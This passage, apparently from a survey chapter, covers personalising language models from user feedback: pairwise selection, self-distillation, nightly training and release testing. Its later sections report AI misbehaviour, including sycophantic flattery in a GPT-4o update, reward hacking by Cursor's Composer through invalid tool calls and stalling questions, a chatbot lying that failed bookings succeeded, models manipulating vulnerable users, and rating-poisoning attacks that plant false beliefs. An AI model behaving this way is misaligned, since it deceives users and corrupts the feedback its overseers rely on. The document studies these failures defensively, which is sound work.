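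CODuel describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's prediction of which style suits the question. The same student can therefore get a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation.

CODuel fits a distribution of these numbers to completed sessions and uses it as the starting guess for the next student, then updates the guess after every choice. It ignores the distribution if fewer than eight students have finished, or if the distribution has not predicted earlier students' choices better than learning about each student alone.

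The table shows the percentage of random selection's excess regret that each method removed, on topics and students that the researchers did not use to design CODuel. Each group had 350 arrivals.

| Method | New written profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| CODuel without sharing | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best rival method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
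| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best fixed linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Sharing helped more as more students arrived. CODuel's excess regret was 14–16% lower than without sharing in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27–31% lower in the last quarter. Early users of a new service would therefore benefit less from sharing than later ones.

Sharing information between users carelessly can give worse results than learning about each user alone. On the new written profiles, two methods that learned the population's average removed only 23% of the excess regret, less than learning about each student alone did. Puech and colleagues suggest that these methods pulled their estimates towards an average that fitted the students badly, a milder form of the problem in the pooled 70/30 example. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, sharing without the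 safeguard raised excess regret 13% above the level for learning alone.

CODuel can also show a slightly worse pair now if the student's choice would help later, but this made no significant difference in development tests. Choosing informative pairs did help a great deal in T-POP and PReF. One possible reason for the difference is that a system with a good starting guess has less left to learn.

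A language model played the students and made their choices. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons, and the model agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, slightly more often than the two agreed with each other (69.6%). This agreement supports the model's choices for the students as described, but it does not show that real students behave like the descriptions. Puech and colleagues warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

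### Selecting among finished replies

A developer who uses a model through a company's interface may be unable to adjust its tokens, but can still ask it for several replies and show the best. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization*, study this best-of-$K$ selection, in which the user sees only one reply and rates it. They divide the loss from an imperfect reply into two parts:

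$$\underbrace{f_{\text{best possible}} - f_{\text{best of } K}}_{\text{generation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{f_{\text{best of } K} - f_{\text{shown}}}_{\text{selection gap}}$$

Suppose the ideal laptop answer is worth 1.0 to the user, the best of five candidates 0.8 and the one shown 0.6. The generation gap, between the ideal answer and the best candidate, is 0.2, and so is the selection gap, between the best candidate and the one shown. Learning about the user can close only the selection gap. Generating more candidates shrinks the generation gap up to a point, but makes the best one harder to identify. If all the candidates are long, scoring cannot select a short one, so the developer should vary the prompts used to generate them.

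The algorithm estimates a candidate reply's value by averaging the user's ratings of similar earlier replies. It adds a bonus when those replies are few or not very similar, and shows the candidate with the highest total. It can also pool the ratings of users who rank replies in the same order, even if some give higher ratings than others.

Ma and colleagues tested it on 2,000 real questions, with 11 answers to each in different styles and eight artificial users in two groups. The best answer was worth 1 point and the worst −1. Random selection lost an average of 1.41 points per reply, and its results imply about 2,000 interactions per user. Learning from one user's ratings reduced the loss to 1.21 points with two candidate answers and 0.60 with ten. Pooling ratings within the groups that the algorithm detected reduced the loss by a further 1% to 11%.

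The artificial tastes were unusual. One group disliked verbose answers and disliked concise answers, but liked answers meant to be both. A sum of style weights cannot represent this pattern, so the test favoured the new method over the simpler linear methods it beat. The amount of feedback needed is a bigger obstacle. At 20 messages a day, a user would take 100 days to reach 2,000 interactions and would have to rate every reply.

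Selection needs far fewer answers if the system treats each one as free of error. UserAlign, a method by Pădurean and colleagues, does this. It chooses a reply from a fixed pool of 20 to 40 by asking the user for comparisons, and rules out any set of tastes that contradicts an answer. In principle, five answers could pick one reply out of 32. But if each answer matches the user's lasting preference 80% of the time, as the earlier repeat test suggests, all five will match it only 33% of the time.

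*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) selects among prompts instead of replies. The system builds 400 descriptions of a suitable assistant from a user's history and compares replies written under two of them at a time. In a test where another AI model made the choices, with ten comparisons per question, the final replies beat ordinary ones 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best rival method. A person would have to read 20 replies before getting the final answer, which might be tolerable for an important letter but not for a question about monitors. The method also needs a history, so it does not help new users.

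### Feedback, access, delay and effort

These methods suit different products. The table compares the four main ones, using the amounts of feedback in their tests.

| Method | Feedback from the user | Access to the model | Delay | User's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-POP | 5–20 choices for most of the gain | Token probabilities | 23 seconds for a short reply | Read two replies while the system learns |
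| PReF | 5–20 choices | Finished replies are enough | Time to generate and score several replies | Answer a short set of comparisons |
| CODuel | 24 choices, plus earlier users' sessions | System prompt | Time to generate two replies | Read two replies to every question |
| Best-of-$K$ (Ma and colleagues) | About 2,000 ratings | Finished replies | Time to generate and score $K$ replies | Read one reply and rate it |

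Generating replies in parallel limits the delay but not the cost. In the earlier budget, a reply from an 8-billion-parameter model cost about an eighth of a cent to generate. Nine extra candidates for each of a user's 600 monthly messages would cost about $6.75 a month, while one extra reply for a comparison would cost $0.75. The developer could reduce both costs by generating extra replies only where tastes matter, such as for advice and writing. Selection also makes it easy to check every candidate against the common standard of accuracy before applying the user's score.

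The user's time may be the scarcer resource. A 378-token reply has about 280 words. At an assumed 240 words a minute, reading a second reply takes about 70 seconds, so 20 comparisons take about 24 minutes. Typing "shorter, please" takes a few seconds. If users compare replies only when they feel like it, at the earlier assumed rate of one comparison every five days, 20 comparisons take 100 days.

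PReF's approach seems the easiest to fit into a consumer chatbot. A new user could compare five pairs of short samples, skip the rest and see single replies from then on. The system could show another pair when its predictions start to fail. It should also let the user reject both replies, as Fradkin and colleagues' simulation does, because the system learns little about what a good answer would be from a forced choice between two bad ones.

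Some systems avoid comparisons. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a survey chatbot that learns which kind of follow-up question works best for each person. It starts with estimates from 96 earlier conversations and updates them after every answer, based on the answer's length, specificity, emotion and self-disclosure. Over 10 to 15 exchanges, this produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the quality of answers. The signal suits a survey, whose purpose is to get people to say more. In other chatbots, a long and emotional message may be a complaint, so the system would have to interpret what the user wrote before learning from it.

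## Updating the model's weights from its own users' replies

Most users rate few replies, but many give feedback in their own messages. Jin and colleagues found feedback in about a quarter of WildChat messages. At that rate, a user who sends 20 messages a day would give feedback about five times a day, compared with the one rating every five days assumed earlier. If software can turn these messages into a training signal, the developer doesn't have to pay for labels, and the changes to the weights last after the conversation ends.

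### Scoring the same reply twice

A model that reads "shorter, please" can usually write a better reply. Self-distillation trains the model to write that better reply before anyone complains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the idea to ordinary conversations:

1. The software records the conversation up to the user's request ($x$), the model's reply ($y$) and the user's next message ($o$).
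2. It adds the next message to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The same model rereads its old reply and calculates how probable each token would have been with that message in view. It does not write a new reply.
4. The software compares these probabilities with the original ones.
5. A training step makes a token more probable if its probability rose and less probable if it fell.

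Let $p_i$ be the original probability of token $i$, and $q_i$ its probability with the follow-up in view. The training signal is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the long answer about laptops began "There are many factors to consider". The model originally gave the token "There" a probability of 0.40. With "shorter, please" in its context, the model gives the token a probability of 0.05, so the signal is $\ln(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.08$. The table also includes two other tokens from the same reply.

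| Token | Original probability | With the follow-up in view | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There", opening a general introduction | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| The name of the recommended laptop | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| "the", in the middle of a sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

One complaint therefore makes the introduction less likely and the recommendation more likely, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole reply. A single update moves 0.40 only slightly towards 0.05.

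The same procedure can also be written as a loss to minimise, with the model that has seen the follow-up as the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$, and the bar means training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. This version compares the probabilities of every possible token at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler version, which compares them only for the tokens in the reply and gives the same update on average.

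Rescoring and training on an 800-token conversation with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about 0.03 cents in computing, using the method in the earlier budget, while a crowd worker's comparison costs $1.30. The developer still needs enough memory to train the model.

Many follow-up messages contain no feedback on the previous reply. In one case, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for the product of two numbers. The signal was close to zero on every token, so the model learned almost nothing. Changes of topic sometimes produced a weakly positive signal.

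Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that conditioning the model on the follow-up changes the probabilities of its replies according to Bayes' rule. If one reply would draw that follow-up twice as often as another, conditioning on it doubles the first reply's probability relative to the second's.

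Taken literally, the derivation could teach the model the opposite of what the user asked for. People ask for something shorter after long replies, so "shorter, please" is evidence that the reply was long. The method avoids this by prompting the model to use the message as guidance. The support for the method therefore comes more from experiments than from the derivation.

### Results on real conversations

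The main experiment used 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. These conversations supplied about 50,000 follow-ups. The table shows scores before and after training, with an extra row for 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

| Model | General instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
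|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

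Most of the gains are modest. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gains on it are only one to seven more prompts answered correctly. The largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval for the 4-billion-parameter model, came with a loss of 1.2 points on maths and coding.

The gains did not come from imitating the recorded replies, which older OpenAI models had written. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those replies lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Encouragingly, complaints about one model's replies could still improve another model.

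### One simulated user

Training on thousands of people's follow-ups still produces one model for everyone. To test adaptation to one person, Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After each summary, the simulated user commented briefly on its style, and Qwen3-4B trained on the comments in batches of 16.

After 50 interactions, or about three updates, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95% of the time. In another run, the user's taste switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, and further training reversed what the model had learned.

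At 20 messages a day, collecting 200 comments takes ten days if every reply gets one. At WildChat's rate of feedback, it takes about 38 days, and many of the comments will concern something other than style.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also put a full description of the user's preferences in the untrained model's prompt. The trained model did as well as the prompted one, and sometimes better. If a preference fits in a sentence, a saved note therefore achieves about the same result immediately. Weight updates have more to offer when a user keeps correcting replies in ways that are hard to summarise, but the experiment did not test such preferences.

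As in the T-POP tests, the same kind of model both played the user and judged the results, and it judged them only on style, not accuracy.

### Rewriting the reply instead

Jin and colleagues use the follow-up to produce a new reply. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions.

In the first, the model rewrites its unsatisfactory reply in the light of the user's comment. The rewrite and the original form a comparison, with the rewrite as the winner, and DPO trains on it. The software also summarises the user's past conversations as a written persona, $p$, and includes it in the prompt, so the score in the DPO loss becomes

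$$s_\theta(x,p,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,p)}$$

The model thus learns that a short answer is better for a user whose persona mentions brevity, without learning that everyone wants one.

The second version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies to each one, a reward model that is given the persona scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the comparison.

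Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original replies in conversations from 100 WildChat users. An AI judge used each user's earlier conversations to predict which reply the user would prefer. Every model in the table received a persona.

| Training | Better fit to the user | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| New replies written without the follow-up | 54.6% | 47.3% |
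| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Training on replies rewritten from scratch, without the users' comments, raised the win rate by 16 points, about two-thirds of the overall improvement from guided rewrites. Using the comments added the other 7.6 points. In a smaller check, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

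Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Guided rewrites raised the score by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 points without it. But the filter may also remove examples that reflect unusual tastes, since Jin and colleagues count "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise. It could treat a sincere request for one-word answers as a bad example.

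Other researchers disagree about how much models learn from the comments. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on them improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) attributes the mixed results to how researchers measure improvement. On real user data, replies revised with the feedback resolved the user's complaint 16–27% more often than replies revised without it, but AI judges often failed to notice the correction. For instance, a judge that favors detail may mark down an answer shortened at the user's request.

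RLHI also trained on a fixed set of old conversations. A new user benefits immediately only through the persona, which the software can update between conversations. The shared weights don't change until the next round of training. The model improved more when it was trained on data from 1,268 people than on the same amount of data from ten.

### How far a lesson should reach

What a model can learn from a user's reply of "Shorter, please" depends on the original request. If the user asked for two paragraphs and got six, the model made a mistake it should avoid with everyone. If the user didn't mention length, the long answer was acceptable, and the reply expresses that user's preference.

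Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build a method around this distinction. The model first splits a follow-up into separate points, then compares each point with the original request:

- A requirement is something every fully correct answer to the request must satisfy. The model learns it as default behaviour.
- A refinement is compatible with the request, but a correct answer could leave it out. The model learns to apply it only in suitable cases.
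- Anything else, such as a new request or an unclear reaction, does not enter training.

In one set of real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in users' messages as requirements, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither. Training on whole messages would therefore mix general corrections with a larger number of remarks that should not change the model's default behaviour.

The system trains two adapters. The first learns requirements by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second takes the request and the first adapter's reply, and either leaves the reply alone or outputs what to change, in which case the first adapter revises the reply once. The second adapter needs training examples of replies that should be left alone. Without them, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

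The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results after training on 15,000 examples of real feedback.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation from the whole follow-up | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Selective method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

The middle row contradicts the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose method improved the same base model on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues used a different set of conversations and trained an adapter to match their other methods, so it isn't clear which difference caused the losses. An independent test on the original data would help. Until then, developers can't assume that raw follow-ups will improve a model.

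The selective method also uses the request and the reply, not the user's identity, to decide where a refinement applies. Its instructions forbid the second adapter from assuming a preference that the user hasn't shown. It can learn that busy managers tend to need short emails, but recording that one user wants short shopping advice would require a separate note or adapter.

### Training while the user is away

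The weights do not have to change during a conversation. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that extracts training signals from users' corrections and repeated requests. It trains on a separate server, so training does not delay the model's next reply. Training can also wait until the user is asleep. In *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), a second model repairs an agent's failed attempts overnight, and the system replays each repair to check that it works before training on it.

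Nightly training can run on the user's own device, which keeps private conversations there. Using a small adapter makes this practical. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), training an adapter for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took one to four minutes a night, and the whole system fitted on one 24 GB GPU.

Kongsilp studied what happens when such updates continue for weeks or months. Each day, a small Qwen model attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user. Each night, the software trained the model's adapter on the attempts a judge accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, called lives, for up to a year each.

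### What happened over a year

Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what the user wanted. The model started with an average score of about 13 out of 100 on tasks it never trained on. The table shows how the average changed with different judges.

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 | 61 after a year (one life) |
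| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate lives) |
| A separate model reading the user's reaction, final version | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | Not tested |

The two self-judging groups had reached 55 and 45 on day 7 before they declined. The model had accepted some of its own failures, and training on them made further failures more likely. Four adapter designs, including some meant to protect old learning, did not prevent the decline.

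One advantage of a separate judge is that the learner's training cannot change it. Kongsilp trained a second small model to score each attempt from the user's reaction, without seeing the work. The first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly, but the next had to handle users who were polite about failures. In one case, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The learner bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks.

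Three of five lives collapsed after learning from one to three failed attempts on the first night. There are few lessons early on, so each one has a large effect. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3.

The final version of the judge first checked whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five lives then scored 53 to 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after one mistaken lesson. But this judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the judge with access to the true outcome. By day 60, the other four lives' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22.

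These scores mostly measure how often the model completed a purchase. Before training, it did so in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A life "collapsed" when the model stopped buying anything. The judges' effects are also hard to isolate completely, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model could retry failed tasks and learn from the retries.

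### When the user cannot see the mistake

Kongsilp's second setting was a customer-service benchmark in which the model changed bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customers could not see the database, so they often thanked the model sincerely after it had failed. The separate judge correctly recognized their gratitude, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

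Reading reactions more accurately cannot solve this problem, because the customers did not know the answer. The same would happen with the laptop question if the reply gave the wrong battery life and the user thanked the model. The user's comments are good evidence about length and tone, which the user can see in the reply, but facts and completed actions need a separate check. *Sleep-Time Training* offers one such check, which is to replay a task before learning from it.

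### Forgetting

Narrow training can damage other skills, as it did Llama 2's ability to write rhyming poems, even when every training example is correct. In the customer-service test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's overall score also fell, from 23% to 13%, when it was trained only on verified successes. About 72% of its training examples came from airline tasks, which were the easiest for it. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which was not in its training, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three lives and 20 to 40 test tasks in each area, so the smaller changes may be noise.

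The usual remedy, which Meta also used, is to replay old examples alongside new ones. Kongsilp's system replayed only the most recent examples, and the mixture was as uneven across skills as the lessons were. Balancing the examples across skills might help, but he did not test this.

Replay may have contributed to the slow fading in WebShop, though Kongsilp leaves the cause open. The replay set held roughly 45 lessons, so each lesson stayed for about two nights when 20 new ones arrived a day, but about three weeks when only two did. The fading models therefore trained repeatedly on the same few attempts. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test whether having so few new lessons causes the decline.

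Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model's earlier preferences stayed strong as it learned compatible new ones. They trained one model for 1,500 interactions to avoid emoji, then to drop filler praise, and then to answer directly with little formatting. They did not test whether the model kept unrelated skills.

In self-distillation, the teacher can drift as well. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that even a slowly updated teacher damaged reasoning more than a fixed one. Training made the model more confident, that model became the teacher, and the next update increased its confidence again. But a fixed teacher goes out of date, as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out, while a rapidly updated one can amplify noise. For a personal adapter, a fixed teacher is at least easy to keep, because switching the adapter off restores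 the original model.

### Why the short and long tests disagree

In one test, a simulated user got better summaries within 50 interactions. In another, which differed in almost every respect, many of Kongsilp's models were worse after two months than after two weeks.

| | Self-distillation for one user | Nightly training |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 0.6 or 1.7 billion |
| Training steps | About 12 for 200 interactions | Up to 560 in two weeks and 14,600 in a year |
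| What the model learns | Writing style | How to complete tasks |
| Feedback | A direct comment on each reply | Often polite, vague or absent |
| Can the user see the result? | Yes | In the shop, but not in customer service |

The most obvious difference is duration. Kongsilp's self-judging models also looked successful for the first week, so a test that ended then would have missed their decline. A short test of self-distillation cannot rule out a similar decline later.

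The methods also respond differently when a user's reaction is misread. Kongsilp's system copies a whole attempt once the judge accepts it, so one polite "thank you" after a failed attempt can teach the model every step of it. Self-distillation changes only the tokens that the follow-up makes more or less probable, and a "thank you" may affect few of them. Polite replies could therefore mislead it less, but neither study tested this over months with polite users.

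Kongsilp's method depends largely on approval, which real users seldom express. Only 1.25% of WildChat messages were praise, which works out to one every four days for someone who sends 20 messages a day. Self-distillation can use complaints, which are far more common.

### Larger models and real users

A larger model might avoid some of these failures. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation works poorly when the base model can't understand the feedback in its prompt. A larger model may also judge its own work better. But it can still misread people. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled training data for Kongsilp's judge mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

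Simulated users make the problem look easier than it is. Li and colleagues had an AI judge check whether feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. In simulated conversations, 97.0% of the first opportunities for feedback met the standard, compared with 50.4% in real ones. Real users also change their minds, leave without comment and complain about things the model did earlier. (Some may also try to train the model into unsafe behaviour on purpose.)

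The closest test with real people changed the prompt instead of the weights. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave ten people a desktop assistant that watched their screens and learned when to offer help. It ran on a local GPU and adapted from ratings, dismissed suggestions and requests for help. Over a week, its score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, on a measure combining how often users welcomed its offers with how often it offered help when they wanted it. In a separate test with simulated users, they compared prompt changes with a trained adapter, using the same feedback for both. The prompt did better on two of three models and the adapter on the third, so changing the weights was not reliably better than changing the prompt.

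## Testing fast updates and catching harmful ones

On the timetable estimated earlier, a new model spends two weeks in tests and trials before everyone gets it. A developer who cuts the whole cycle to a few hours loses most of the time needed to find slower-emerging faults. Reviewers may need days of ordinary use to notice that a model's manner has changed, and a short trial cannot show whether people who liked a reply still use the product days later. In a week-long trial, Meta found problems with the twelfth version of its character model, which had scored unusually well offline.

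Jackson and colleagues argue the opposite for Cursor. Offline training relies on simulations, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real programmers trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempt at reward hacking is in effect a bug report.

That holds for faults that users can see and dislike. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run, but someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may well click thumbs-up. In April 2025, a sycophantic model passed both OpenAI's offline tests and its trial with real users.

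### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it said made better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing reward signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

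The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update despite the testers' unease because its metrics were good.

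OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday.

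The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so the rollback removed only the worst of the problem. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

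### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. The honest reply leads by 0.7 points when the main signal has 90% of the weight, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 when that weight drops to 60%.

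Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot say how much the thumbs data contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train HH again without the data, leave everything else unchanged and compare the two models, and it has not published such an experiment.

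OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for some users and clearer announcements of small updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its next major model directly against sycophancy, by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the everyday version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test, some of this improvement may be limited to the kinds of sycophancy that the grader detects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added a test for emotional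 reliance on the chatbot.

### Reward hacking that users may not report

Cursor has published two cases of reward hacking by Composer. The model calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns one point, a failure loses one, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then averages −0.4 points, while an invalid call scores zero. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

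The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it was not penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, so no single conversation would look wrong. But the share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

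Han and colleagues used simple counts to find a similar fault at Meta. They had trained one version of the Meta AI chatbot with a heavy weight on predicted Love reactions. In the A/B test, Love reactions rose by 28%, the most of the three versions tested. But the version's helpfulness score had fallen by 16%, and it had started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. People tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

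Nie and colleagues found the same bias towards endings in thumbs-up data from Meta's AI characters. Users also tended to press the button after the final answer but not after a useful clarifying question, so the model that predicted their clicks learned to favour long replies over questions. This is one reason Meta does not use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Correcting the reward may not be enough, because the policy also copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. So a developer has to count such features in the model's actual replies.

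### Harm to a few users

Average scores can miss harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged habits such as drug use, while the rest did not. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and encouraged the habits only with them. If a model gave harmful replies to all of that 2% and to nobody else, its overall rate of harmful replies would be only 2%. The therapist model scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

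The obvious remedies worked poorly. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

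The experiment used small models and simulated users, some of whom reacted unrealistically. It shows what training on such feedback can produce, but it doesn't show how often this happens in products. Later results from OpenAI and Meta make the first step more credible, since ordinary users' clicks pushed those models towards flattery and empty cheerfulness. Neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable users.

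Personal information can also make a model more agreeable without further training. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people. They asked models for advice on personal disputes, with and without this material, and had an AI judge check whether each reply found fault with the user. Adding a memory profile, a summary of information about the person, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, so developers can apparently avoid the effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

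In May 2025, OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues later found a broad effect in several models. A test that asks every question in an empty conversation would miss this effect.

### Poisoned ratings

Some users reward bad behaviour on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a logged case in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a model to break its safety rules. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who could only write prompts and rate replies could plant false information in a model that all users share.

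This worked in small models. With 200 malicious ratings in a training set of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the change.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any malicious ratings. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data.

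The effect was weaker when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing between two. In most of those tests, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news, but insecure programming habits still appeared in 60% of coding answers. Hillel and colleagues also could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

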